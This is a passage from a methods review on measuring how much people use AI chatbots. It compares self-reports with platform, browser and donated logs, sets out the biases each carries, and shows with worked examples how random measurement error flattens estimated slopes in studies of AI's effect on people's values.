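Estimating weights also requires people whose use has changed. A steady user's weighted dose is their weekly exposure multiplied by the sum of the weights, so moving from a four-week half-life to a twelve-week one multiplies every steady user's dose by about 2.2. The programmer still has five times the advice-seeker's dose, and dividing the model's slope by 2.2 gives exactly the same predictions as before. Data from steady users alone therefore can't show which half-life is right, however many users there are.

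The lapsed user does provide information, because their dose grows more than sixfold with the same change. So do people who have just started, or who use AI heavily only during exams. But people often start or stop for reasons that may also affect their values, such as a new job or a loss of trust in the chatbot. An experiment could avoid this by randomly assigning people to have the same number of conversations either early or late in the study.

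When the data contain little information about timing, researchers may be tempted to try many half-lives and report the one with the strongest result. If a researcher ran ten independent tests of an effect that didn't exist, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 40%. Doses with similar half-lives are closely related, so the chance would be lower here, but still well above 5%. Researchers can avoid this bias by fixing a main half-life before seeing the outcomes and reporting the others as checks, or by choosing the half-life using one half of the sample and testing it on the other.

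### Two windows in a study of stress

Belal, Luong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Association Between Internet Use and Perceived Stress in Adults*, compared two fixed time windows in the same people. They tracked German adults' browsing for seven months and asked them about their stress once a month, on a scale from 0 to 40. They added up the hours each person spent on news, shopping and other kinds of site over the previous 30 days and over the previous two days. The main analyses covered 656 phone users and 526 computer users.

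| Change in stress per extra hour of news | 2-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
| On phones | −0.54 (p = 0.048) | −0.03 (p = 0.33) |
| On computers | −0.50 (p = 0.01) | −0.02 (p = 0.28) |

An extra hour of news use is a larger daily increase over 2 days than over 30, so the coefficients for the two windows aren't directly comparable. One more hour over 2 days is half an hour a day, or 15 hours over 30 days. Multiplying the 30-day coefficients by 15 gives −0.45 for phones and −0.30 for computers, which are much closer to the 2-day figures. Although only recent news use appears to be related to stress, the 30-day estimates are too imprecise to show that older use matters less.

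The stress questions also ask about the past month, so most of the period they cover came before the two days of browsing. Belal and colleagues suggest that people under stress may avoid the news, in which case the stress would explain the browsing.

They also repeated the analysis for 13 subgroups by age, gender, income and stress level, on both devices and in both windows. Together with the full sample, that makes 56 combinations, each with eight or nine measures of internet use. Even if internet use had no relation to stress, we'd expect more than 20 of those results to have a p-value below 0.05.

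## How closely people's reports match their logs

A recency-weighted dose requires a dated record of a person's use. Researchers without one often rely on self-reports, in which people estimate their own use in a survey. Comparisons with use logged by a platform, browser or device show that self-reports are rarely accurate and rank people only roughly by how much they use the technology. Most of these comparisons concern phones and social media, and there is much less evidence on AI.

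### What a survey question asks of memory

Suppose a survey asks how many minutes a day someone used AI in the past week. To answer correctly, the person must have noticed each use, and must then recall it, add up the time and fit the total to the answer scale. They can make an error at any of these steps.

People sometimes use AI without noticing. Someone reading search results may not realise that a model wrote the summary at the top of the page, and some people in the Pew survey described earlier were unsure whether they read such summaries. People also differ in what they count as use. *How Well Do People Report Time Spent on Facebook?* (Ernala, Burke and colleagues, 2020) notes that some people may count reading the site's email notifications as time on Facebook, while others count only scrolling and typing.

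People find it hard to recall AI use that is frequent and routine. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* that people struggle to tell apart and recall events that happen often and blend into daily life. Much digital media use also consists of very short interactions during other activities. The programmer's 40 weekly messages, scattered over ten hours of coding, fit this description.

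Even people who remember all their use can have trouble adding it up. Ernala and colleagues suggest that when people average their use over a week, some leave out days when they didn't open the app. If the advice-seeker's two weekly hours fall on two evenings, their daily average is 17 minutes over seven days but 60 minutes over the two. Answers also depend on the period named in the question. In week 24, the lapsed user would truthfully answer zero for the past week but might answer eight hours for a typical week.

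The answer scale can also influence what people report. A question that asks for hours may lead people to assume they use AI for more than an hour a day. Someone who uses AI for 50 minutes a day may think of themselves as a fairly heavy user if the highest choice is "more than 1 hour", but as a light user if it is "more than 3 hours".

### Accuracy and correlation

A self-report is accurate if the number is right. Self-reports correlate with logs if the people who report more use are the ones who used more. One can be good while the other is bad, as in these two invented groups of five people:

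| Group | Weekly hours in the log | Weekly hours reported | Largest error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | 200% | 1 |
| B | 9.6, 9.8, 10, 10.2, 10.4 | 10, 10, 10.5, 9.5, 10 | 7% | −0.22 |

Everyone in group A reports three times their real hours, so ranking them by reported hours gives the same order as ranking them by real hours. Everyone in group B reports within 7% of their real hours, but those hours are so similar that small errors put people in the wrong order.

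Group B's reports would be fine for estimating average AI use, but useless for testing whether heavier users change more. Group A's reports would work much better for that. If group A's values shifted by 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4 points, as in the earlier example, the correlation between reported hours and value shift would still be 0.8, but the slope would fall from 0.4 points per hour to 0.13, because people report three hours for every hour they actually use AI.

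Real studies can look like group A. In one study of 45 people, which Parry and colleagues treated as an outlier, self-reports and logs correlated at 0.87, far higher than usual. Yet people reported an average of 73 minutes, and the logged average was 4 minutes.

### Phones and social media

Parry and colleagues searched for studies that measured digital media use by both self-report and log, and 47 qualified. These provided 106 effect sizes, of which 66 were correlations between logged use and people's estimates of their use. The pooled correlation was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42).

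This is a modest level of agreement. If both measures followed a bell curve and two people were picked at random, the one who reported more use would also have more logged use about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

The other 40 effect sizes compared logs with questionnaires on problematic use, which cover things like excessive use. The pooled correlation was only 0.25, so a high score for problematic use is a poor substitute for a record of heavy use. This isn't necessarily a fault in the questionnaires, since a person can feel unable to control a habit that takes 20 minutes a day.

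The researchers compared the average report with the average log in 49 cases. The two were within 5% of each other in only three cases. Reports were too high in 23 cases and too low in the other 23. Pooling all the cases gave reports 21% above the logs, but the interval ran from 6% below to 54% above, so we can't tell whether people generally overestimate. Individuals were presumably further off than these averages, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out when averaged.

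The correlations also varied widely between studies, and the researchers attribute about 92% of that variation to real differences rather than chance. From the spread they report, the true correlation might be about 0.2 in one setting and 0.55 in another. They could not explain the differences, since correlations did not differ clearly between phones and social media, between time and counts of use, or between logging methods. However, 49 of the 66 correlations came from phones, so there were few others to compare them with. A researcher who surveys people about their AI use therefore can't assume that the 0.38 figure applies.

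Logs also contain errors, such as counting an app running in the background as use. Self-reports may therefore correlate more strongly with people's true use than with logs. Parry and colleagues still consider logs the better measure and recommend them in almost all cases.

### Which questions worked best for Facebook

Ernala and colleagues tested ten survey questions on 49,934 Facebook users in 15 countries. Each person answered one question, and the researchers, two of whom worked at Facebook, matched the answer to the company's server logs. The table shows eight of the ten.

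| Question | Answer format | Too low | Too high | Correlation with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on a typical day | Number | 11% | 89% | 0.29 |
| Minutes a day in the past week | Number | 48% | 52% | 0.25 |
| Hours and minutes a day in the past week | Two numbers | 14% | 86% | 0.24 |
| Time a day in the past week | Six choices | 34% | 39% | 0.40 |
| Times a day they check Facebook | Number | 64% | 35% | 0.27 |
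| Visits a day | Five choices | 49% | 18% | 0.42 |
| How much they usually use it | "Not at all" to "a great deal" | 31% | 45% | 0.26 |
| Use compared with most people | Five choices | 68% | 11% | 0.23 |

The two best questions offered ranges to choose from, such as 10–30 minutes or 4–8 visits. The researchers recommend the one about time in the past week. Even so, only 27% of people picked the right range, and the average answer was off by 1.2 ranges.

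An error of that size could easily change how the invented users rank. In week 24 the programmer averages 86 minutes a day, the advice-seeker 17 and the lapsed user none, which puts them in the fourth, second and first of the six ranges. If the advice-seeker answered one range too low and the lapsed user one too high, they would swap places.

Part of the advantage of fixed ranges may come from how the correlation was calculated rather than from better recall. The researchers first sorted the logged times into the same ranges, so a few extreme values couldn't distort the result. For questions that asked for a number, they had to limit extreme answers separately, because 77 people said they used Facebook 24 hours a day.

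These questions also show that answers can become more accurate without correlating better with the logs. People who gave a number of hours reported four a day on average, against 1.3 in the logs. Asking for minutes instead cut the average error from 189 minutes to 88, but the correlation with the logs was slightly lower. Overestimates and underestimates were also nearly equal in number on the minutes question, so it could look unbiased in a summary even though answers were off by almost an hour and a half on average.

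Some of the apparent exaggeration may come from how Facebook counted time. Its log stopped counting at the last click or scroll if there wasn't another within 30 seconds, so it missed some of the time people spent reading. This problem would be worse for chatbots, whose answers can take minutes to read. For the advice-seeker's morning described earlier, a report of 15 minutes would match the log exactly under a 30-minute gap rule, but would be ten times the logged time under Phang and colleagues' rule.

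People can't tell how accurate their own answers are. On average they rated their accuracy between "somewhat" and "very" accurate, but their ratings barely correlated with their actual error (r = −0.07). Dropping the answers of people who feel unsure would therefore do little to improve a study.

On most questions, the size of the error also depended on how much people used Facebook. Heavier users and younger people made larger errors on the questions that asked for a number. On the two best questions, error was not significantly related to logged use. People in the sample had spent 115% more time on the site in the past month than a random sample of users, so light users may be under-represented in these results.

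Ernala and colleagues advise researchers to ask participants, where possible, to report the time shown by a time-tracking tool on their phone. Otherwise, they suggest treating self-reported time as a noisy measure of how someone's use ranks against other participants' rather than as an exact number of minutes.

### How much people use AI

At least four studies from 2025 and 2026 compare how much people say they use AI with how much they actually use it, but only one of them links the two measures for the same individuals. That study, described in PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI*, used up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the public. The rank correlation between reported and recorded AI use was 0.329. A rank correlation compares only the order of people on each measure, so it would be 1 even if everyone reported three times their recorded use.

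If both measures followed a bell curve, then in about 61% of pairs of people, the one who reported more AI use would also have more in their browsing records. That is almost the same as for phones and social media. But most people in the study used AI so little that it made up less than 1% of their browsing, according to PsyPost. When many people have only a few visits, one forgotten visit can change how they rank, so self-reports might rank people better in a sample with more varied use. Browsing records also miss use in phone apps, which would lower the correlation even if people reported their use perfectly.

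A rank correlation doesn't show whether people report too much or too little. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they report too little. When asked directly, 11% of 504 people who take paid surveys on the research platform Prolific said they had used AI to help complete a study. Among 408 other Prolific workers who donated their ChatGPT histories, the records showed that 68% had done so.

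All the donors used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of the people surveyed. That difference can't explain the whole gap. Even if everyone who admitted to using AI was a weekly ChatGPT user, only 18% of weekly users would have admitted it (11.3 ÷ 0.63). The donors may have differed in other ways, though. The 68% could also be somewhat too high, because a single wrongly flagged submission is enough to count someone as having used AI, and the donors averaged more than 1,700 submissions each.

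People may under-report AI use because they are embarrassed. To test this, Sehgal and colleagues gave another 1,996 people lists of statements and asked only how many were true. Some lists included a statement about using AI on a study. The rise in the average count for those lists estimates the share of people the statement applied to, without revealing anyone's answer. This estimate was 14%, not significantly higher than the 11% who admitted it openly.

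Forgetting may be more important. The 21 heaviest users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The other donors averaged about seven each, out of roughly 1,600 submissions over as much as three years. Someone could easily forget seven occasions, or not think of a quick question to ChatGPT as help.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants in total. The first compared predictions with behaviour. One group said whether they would prefer to do various short tasks alone or with AI, and another group did the tasks with a chatbot available.

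| Tasks | Said they would use AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 20% | 38% |
| Harder | 46% | 57% |
| All | 33% | 47% |

The gap was widest for trivial tasks. For five of them, including adding 27 and 56, about 2% of people on average said they would use AI, but 21% to 54% of the other group used it. One of the five was a version of the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several, so the underestimate wasn't limited to neutral tasks.

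This experiment tested people's predictions of their own behavior rather than their memory of it. The second group also had a chatbot in front of them, which may have encouraged them to use it. Still, people who don't think they use AI for small tasks may also leave those tasks out when surveyed about their use.

The fourth comparison points to little error in either direction. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared survey answers from 24 people with ChatGPT histories from a group of 24 donors. Activity on a typical day and minutes per session were similar in the two groups, but the survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions a week than the histories showed.

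To protect privacy, Voncken did not link survey answers to individual histories, so the thesis can't provide a correlation between the two. Group averages could be similar even if every person's estimate was badly wrong. With only 24 people in each group, Voncken could also have missed a fairly large difference in amount.

### What people use AI for

Voncken found larger differences between the survey and the histories in how people used ChatGPT. The share of people whose typical prompt was a short paragraph was about 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the histories, while the share whose typical prompt was one line was about 42 points lower. People reported a median of two kinds of task in the survey, but their histories included a median of four. They were especially likely to leave out coding and translation.

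Reported and logged tasks may differ partly because a classifier can find a task that someone did once months ago, while a survey respondent may tick only their main uses. The difference in prompt length is harder to explain this way, because both measures concerned typical prompts. People may remember the long prompts they took care over and forget short follow-ups like "shorter, please". If so, they would also tend to underestimate how many messages they send.

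Cheng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on kinds of use. Before showing 52 people an analysis of their donated chat histories, they asked them to rank how often they had used AI in each of the eight roles described earlier, such as making a decision for them or suggesting options. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent role. Random guessing would have given six or seven correct answers on average.

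People tended to underreport asking AI for verdicts and overreport asking it for help in thinking. When some kind of verdict request was among a person's three most common uses, they ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for requests for help in thinking. When they listed a request for help in thinking among their top three, it was actually in their bottom three 40% of the time, compared with 12% for verdict requests. Across the whole group, having AI make decisions ranked third in the self-reports but first in the logs.

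The figures of 49% and 19% did not change when the researchers limited the data to the past six months, the period the survey asked about. Older use, which in some histories went back to 2022, therefore does not explain the mismatch between people's reports and their logs.

A more serious problem is that people and the classifier may have applied the categories differently. The survey described the two kinds of use in plain language, as the AI telling people what to think or do and as the AI helping them work it out. Someone who asks "What should I do this evening?" and then rejects most of the suggestions might honestly call that help in thinking, while the classifier would probably label it a request for a decision.

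After seeing the results, 92% of people agreed that the analysis accurately reflected their use. This is weak support for the labels, because people had just seen charts illustrated with examples from their own chats. Their responses do suggest that many hadn't noticed the pattern. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

These 52 regular users of chatbots for personal matters were also an unusual group, because 87 other people qualified but did not complete the study. People who use AI mainly for coding might misjudge their use differently.

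### Which way the errors run

For phones and social media, whether people report too much or too little seems to depend on whether they are reporting time or counts. Facebook users mostly overestimated how much time they spent but underestimated how often they visited. In the studies that Parry and colleagues reviewed, reports of time also tended to be too high and reports of counts too low, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

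The same could be true of AI. The signs of under-reporting in the studies by Sehgal and colleagues and Yu and colleagues concern whether people used AI on particular occasions, not how long they spent. But Voncken's survey group reported more sessions than the histories showed, which doesn't fit this pattern, and none of these studies compared the same people's estimated and logged hours. It is too early to assume that self-reported AI use is generally too high or too low.

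The evidence on the kind of use is somewhat better, because Cheng and colleagues compared each person's answers with that person's usage history. People seem to underestimate how often they ask AI for a verdict, a type of use that might plausibly affect their values. Asking people what share of their use is value-laden is therefore a doubtful way to calculate a content-weighted dose.

But under-reporting doesn't by itself put people in the wrong order. If everyone reported only half of their value-laden messages, the advice-seeker would report 360, the lapsed user 30 and the programmer 5, which leaves their order unchanged. The order could change if some people forgot much more than others, and the errors would do even more harm if they were related to how much a person's values had changed. Cheng and colleagues compared different uses within each person, so their results don't show whether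 the people who asked for the most verdicts also reported the most. Of these AI studies, only the browsing study measured how well self-reports rank people. It found a correlation of 0.329, but for the amount of use, not the kind.

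## What logs leave out

The comparisons between self-reports and logs treat the log as the truth, even though a log covers only one platform, browser or device and many people come across AI in several places. Someone who types to ChatGPT on a laptop, talks to Gemini on a phone and reads AI summaries in search results leaves three separate records, and a researcher usually has only one of them.

### What each kind of log records

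Researchers mainly use four sources of data. A server log holds the messages that pass through one company's product. Browser-tracking software records the pages a person visits. A phone's screen-time record lists how long each app was open. A donated export is a chat history that a user downloads and gives to researchers.

| | Server log | Browser tracking | Screen-time record | Donated export |
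|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of messages | Yes | If it saves page content | No | Yes |
| Phone apps | Yes | No | Minutes only | Yes |
| Other providers | No | Yes, in that browser | Minutes, if they have their own app | Only if donated too |
| Work accounts | Often kept apart | Only on tracked devices | Only on that phone | Usually not |
| Deleted chats | Depends on the company | If recorded at the time | Minutes only | Usually not |
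| AI summaries in search | Only at the search company | If it saves page content | No | No |

A server log is the most complete source for a single product, but the data companies analyse or publish often leave out some of their products and customers. OpenAI says that its public usage data exclude business customers and its coding agent, Codex, and so probably under-represent technical work. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* notes that Chatterji and colleagues' usage study left out business and education accounts, under-18s and people who were not logged in. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from the Claude.ai website, but none from Anthropic's agents, Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

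These omissions could change how the invented users rank. If the programmer did all their coding through an agent, a log of ordinary chats would contain almost none of their 240 hours, and they would fall from first to last among the three chatbot users.

Browser tracking can cover several providers at once. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, used an extension that recorded the address, time and full content of each page participants visited for three months. ChatGPT accounted for 60% of the chatbot use it recorded, Gemini for 20% and Grok for 10%, so ChatGPT's own logs would have missed about 40%. But the extension works only in Chrome on Windows, and the study excluded people with ad blockers and recruited mostly through Facebook ads.

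Screen-time records show how long people used each phone app but not what they did in it. Someone who used the ChatGPT app for ten minutes could have been asking about a recipe or a divorce. If someone opens a chatbot in their phone's browser, the time may count as browsing.

### When the record doesn't match the person

Most logs record use by account rather than by person. Suppose the advice-seeker shares an account with a partner who sends 40 messages a week. The log would show one user with 100 messages a week, and the partner would seem to have no exposure. Someone with separate work and personal accounts would look like two lighter users.

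Deleted and temporary chats make value-laden content particularly hard to measure, since people probably delete the conversations they would least like others to see. If the advice-seeker deleted a third of their value-laden messages and nothing else, a donated export would contain 480 of the 720, and the value-laden share of their use would appear to be 40% instead of 50%.

Voice use can expose people who have no account to AI. When a family asks a chatbot a question aloud over dinner, everyone hears the answer, but the exchange is recorded in only one person's log.

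Logs can also overstate exposure by including text that nobody read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic's staff are unusually heavy users, so logs may overstate exposure less elsewhere.

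### AI summaries in search results

Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* suggests that in March 2025 many people were in a similar position to the invented search reader. The researchers bought that month's browsing records for 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. A script then retrieved the text of the 1.1 million different pages the participants had visited.

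Among the people whose browsing was tracked, 58% did at least one Google search that produced an AI summary, while only 13% visited the website of an AI tool such as a chatbot. At least 45% therefore got a summary without visiting an AI tool in a tracked browser, and a dose based on chatbot visits would be zero for all of them.

The 58% may be too low, because the researchers could detect summaries only on Google and had no data from phone apps or untracked devices. They also couldn't retrieve pages behind a login. But a summary can appear on a page without the person reading it. Amazon and other shopping sites also use AI to summarise customer reviews.

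The newer figures come from surveys. In February 2026, 60% of US adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they read AI search summaries. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 65% said they come across them at least sometimes, and 13% weren't sure how often. We can't tell from these numbers whether exposure has grown since March 2025, because the browsing study counted summaries that appeared during one month, while the surveys relied on what people noticed and remembered.

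Suppose the search reader sees roughly ten summaries a week and reads 50 words of each. Over 24 weeks they would read about 12,000 words, compared with up to 540,000 for the advice-seeker. If 5% of the search reader's words bear on values, the value-laden dose is 600 words, about the length of two or three chatbot answers. That is small, but it's the kind of exposure people are least likely to report.

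### AI-written text and second-hand views

People also read AI-written emails, posts and articles, often without knowing it. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports OpenAI data showing that about a fifth of requests to ChatGPT still concern writing. Some of that text stays with the user, and some goes to colleagues, customers or the public. The writer's log contains the request but doesn't show who read the result. A reader's browser record may contain the finished article, but a researcher would have to work out whether a model wrote it.

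A person can pick up a chatbot's argument from a friend who repeats it in their own words. This isn't exposure as defined here, because the person has no contact with the chatbot's output, but it can still distort a comparison between heavy and light users. Suppose chatbots shift heavy users' values by 4 points, and light users' values shift by 1 point because they talk to heavy users. The difference between the groups is 3 points, which understates the effect on heavy users by a quarter.

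Session logs can't capture such effects. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) acknowledges that the company could previously see little of Claude's impact outside user sessions. In April 2026, Anthropic started a survey that asks people, among other things, how they think AI is changing their work.

### Who shares their data

Donated histories come only from people who are eligible, willing and patient. Of the 932 people who started the survey by Cheng and colleagues, 139 qualified and 52 finished.

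Most of the loss came from the entry criteria. People had to use ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal matters and to have had more than 50 conversations with a chatbot. These criteria suited a study of personal questions, but a study of dose also needs light users.

The rest of the loss came after people had qualified. Participants had to request their history and return a day or more later to upload it, so some may have forgotten. Others may have had conversations they didn't want analysed, even though the file they would share contained labels, dates and totals but no conversation text, and they could inspect it first. If people with the most personal histories were the most likely to drop out, value-laden use would look rarer in the donated data than it was.

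*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used a larger collection of more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 people in the US who were paid to share their ChatGPT and Gemini histories. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, also a larger collection, 73,852 people shared their ChatGPT conversations for twelve months. A year of records is long enough to calculate cumulative and recency-weighted doses. But everyone in both collections opted in, so even these larger samples leave out people who didn't agree to share their conversations.

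Selection can be even stronger in public collections. Zu cautions that ShareChat, which gathers conversations people published through sharing links, is evidence of what users make public, not of ordinary private use. Measuring dose from WildChat is difficult for a different reason, which is that its users are hard to tell apart. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), people could use WildChat's chatbot without an OpenAI account, and the public data identify them only by a scrambled internet address. People who share a household could therefore be counted as one user, and someone who moves between home and work could be counted twice.

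### How being observed changes use

People may behave differently when they know someone is recording them. A person who has installed a browser extension might ask embarrassing questions on their phone instead, and the researcher would mistake the switch for a drop in value-laden use. Donated histories partly avoid this problem because they can cover months or years before the person heard of the study.

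However, donors often receive an analysis of their use in return, which could affect what they do next. After seeing theirs, participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues often said they were dissatisfied and intended to ask AI for fewer verdicts. The researchers did not check whether participants acted on these intentions. A study of value shift could avoid this risk by withholding the analysis until after the final questionnaire.

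### What companies filter out

A company's published analysis may cover only some of the conversations in its logs. The AI Observatory, a project by researchers at MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, tries to provide an independent check. Guo describes in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* how the researchers combined 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, covering about 5,000 users and 52 models. The Observatory reported in 2026 that one company's filtering method dropped 48% of conversations, and that health, relationships and adult topics were over-represented in the dropped conversations.

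*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025), a study of Claude conversations, used such a filter. A model classified each conversation by whether it possibly involved an occupational task. This makes sense for research on work, but it would exclude most questions about a marriage or a loss of faith. If a filter removed only the advice-seeker's 720 value-laden messages, the programmer would then have more messages in total than the advice-seeker.

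Topics can also disappear when companies summarise their data. *AI Fiction in the Wild* observes that recent company reports don't mention erotic content, although the companies may have included it in a broader category.

The Observatory's datasets are also skewed. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) argues that public datasets skew towards casual use. If the 48% comes from data of that kind, a filter that favours work would probably drop a smaller share of a company's traffic. Anthropic has an interest in the question, and outside researchers can't settle it because those in the pilot described earlier received only aggregate results.

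### When one platform's users stand in for everyone

Yin and Ogut show how much a result can depend on whose logs a researcher uses. They studied the occupational exposure scores mentioned earlier. Scores based on platform logs combine how far AI applies to a job with how often people in that job use the platform:

platform score = (representation ratio × true exposure) + task-selection error + random error

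The representation ratio is an occupation's share of the platform's conversations divided by its share of employment. Computing and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4% of US employment, which gives a ratio of about 9.4. For food preparation, the shares are 0.7% and 8.8%, which gives a ratio of about 0.08.

Yin and Ogut call this non-classical measurement error. Classical error is random and unrelated to the true value, but here the scores are most inflated for computing jobs, where AI really can do much of the work. More conversations from the same platform would make the scores more precise but wouldn't remove the distortion.

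The researchers repeated one analysis of US employment with ten sets of conversation shares from Claude and Microsoft Copilot, keeping everything else the same. The estimated relation between exposure and employment after 2022 varied in size by a factor of 1.9. Claude's consumer and enterprise data gave estimates with opposite signs in every release that allowed the comparison, although both channels used the same family of models and the same classification method.

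Dividing each score by its representation ratio removes the part of the error that comes from which occupations use the platform. This correction shrank the estimate based on Claude by 93%, leaving it statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate based on Copilot, whose users are more representative of the workforce, shrank by 42% and remained significant.

The adjustment can't correct for which tasks people do on the platform, because no representative data show how workers divide their AI use among tasks. Yin and Ogut therefore calculate a range. They assume the remaining distortion runs in the same direction as the one they removed, so the true value lies between the original and adjusted estimates. For an original estimate of 1, the range would be 0.58 to 1 with Copilot's data and 0.07 to 1 with Claude's. If the assumption is wrong, the true value could lie outside the range.

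A study of value shift would face a similar problem if it treated people's use of one platform as their total use. The measured dose would be about right for people who mostly use that platform and too low for everyone else, and the two groups might also differ in their values. Researchers can weight a sample to match the population's age or education, but not its willingness to share conversations about a marriage, because nobody knows how common that willingness is.

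### Imperfect logs and apparent zeros

Gaps in a log usually lower its correlation with self-reports, which makes the reports look less accurate than they are. Suppose the browser records behind the earlier correlation of 0.329 correlate at only 0.7 with people's full use. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the reports correlate with full use at about 0.47 (0.329 ÷ 0.7). But browser records miss app use, and if people also forget it when they answer the survey, the errors are related and the true correlation may be lower than 0.47.

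A zero in a log can also be misleading, because the person may use another provider, delete their chats or borrow a partner's account. Recording a zero as "no exposure" for someone who reads AI search summaries would group them with people who never see AI text. A survey question about these summaries could separate the two groups, except among people who don't know whether they read them.

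## How random error flattens the slope

Self-reports and logs both produce doses that differ from people's true doses. Even when the errors are random and average out to zero, they make the estimated slope flatter than the true one. Statisticians call this attenuation, or regression dilution bias (Hutcheon, Chiolero and Hanley, 2010, *Random measurement error and regression dilution bias*). *Reflection on modern methods* (Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) traces the idea to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who worked out in 1904 how much random error shrinks a correlation.

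### Five people with noisy doses

A researcher studying the five people from the earlier slope example might know only the weekly hours they report, not their true hours.

| Person | True hours | Error | Reported hours | Value shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 6 | +3 | 9 | 2 |
| D | 8 | +3 | 11 | 5 |
| E | 10 | −3 | 7 | 4 |

The errors average zero and have no correlation with either the true hours or the value shifts. The average report is still 6 hours. But the slope falls from 0.4 points per hour to 0.21, and the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.58.

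This happens because the errors spread out the reported doses without changing people's outcomes. The highest reports tend to be overestimates, and the lowest tend to be underestimates. D reports ten hours more than B but uses AI for only four hours more. Any effect of AI on the difference in their outcomes therefore comes from four hours of use, but the fitted line spreads it over ten.

### The formula

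The derivation needs two quantities. The variance of a set of numbers is the square of its standard deviation. The covariance of dose and value shift is an average of products: for each person, multiply the distance from the average dose by the distance from the average shift, then average the results. The slope can then be written as:

slope = covariance of dose and value shift ÷ variance of dose

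With the true hours, this is 3.2 ÷ 8 = 0.4. Now replace the true dose with the measured one:

measured dose = true dose + error

The covariance doesn't change, because the errors are unrelated to the value shifts and add nothing to it. It is still 3.2. The variance does change. Since the errors are also unrelated to the true doses, their variance of 7.2 is simply added to the true variance of 8, which makes 15.2. The estimated slope is therefore 3.2 ÷ 15.2, or 0.21. In general:

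estimated slope = true slope × (variance of true dose ÷ variance of measured dose)

The fraction in brackets is the share of the variance in the measured dose that is true variance, here 8 ÷ 15.2, or 0.53. Butland, Armstrong and colleagues (2013) call it the reliability ratio in *Measurement error in time-series analysis*. *Measurement Error*, the US National Cancer Institute's guide for nutrition researchers, derives the same result and calls the fraction the attenuation factor. This kind of random error is the classical error mentioned earlier.

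A larger sample narrows the confidence interval around the flattened slope but doesn't remove the bias. In *Berkson Error*, Arslan (2026) simulated 1,000 studies of 3,000 people each, with a true slope of 0.8 and a reliability ratio of about 0.67. The estimated slopes averaged 0.54, and none of the confidence intervals contained the true value.

Random error in the outcome doesn't flatten the slope. If people answer the values questionnaire carelessly, their scores scatter more widely and the estimate becomes less precise, but the slope in points per hour stays the same on average.

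### What a correlation of 0.38 does to a study

Suppose that true weekly hours have a standard deviation of 4, and that each extra hour is associated with a value shift of 0.05 standard deviations. The correlation between true hours and value shift is then 0.05 × 4, or 0.20. The researcher has only self-reports, which correlate with true hours at 0.38, the figure Parry and colleagues found for phones and social media.

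Under classical error, the reliability ratio is the square of that correlation, so it is 0.38², or 0.144. The slope and the correlation both shrink, but by different amounts:

estimated slope = 0.05 × 0.144 = 0.007

estimated correlation = 0.20 × 0.38 = 0.076

The slope keeps only 14% of its true size, while the correlation keeps 38%. The correlation shrinks less because the errors also widen the spread of reported hours, from a standard deviation of 4 to about 10.5. Each reported hour goes with a very small shift in the outcome, but people typically differ by more reported hours, which partly offsets the loss. Multiplying the true slope by 0.38 would therefore give an expected estimate of 0.019, more than two and a half times the correct value. A slope stated per standard deviation of reported dose, as in many papers, shrinks by the same factor as the correlation.

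Weaker correlations are harder to detect. Researchers often plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05 if the effect is real. The sample this requires is roughly:

people needed = 7.85 ÷ correlation²

Detecting this effect would take about 200 people with perfect records of their hours, or about 1,360 with noisy self-reports. According to the National Cancer Institute, measurement error multiplies a sample's effective size by the square of the correlation between measured and true dose.

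The true correlation might be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55, depending on the setting, and that range makes a large difference.

| Correlation of reports with true hours | Reliability ratio | Estimated slope | Correlation with value shift | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.20 | 200 |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.11 | 650 |
| 0.38 | 0.144 | 0.007 | 0.076 | 1,360 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 4,900 |

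### What the example assumes

The calculation treats logged hours as true hours, because Parry and colleagues compared reports with logs. Bennett, Landry and colleagues (2017), in a *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* in nutrition research, call such an imperfect reference an "alloyed gold standard". If logs correlated with true hours at 0.8, the earlier adjustment for imperfect logs would raise the 0.38 to 0.475. The estimated slope would then be 0.011, and the study would need about 870 people.

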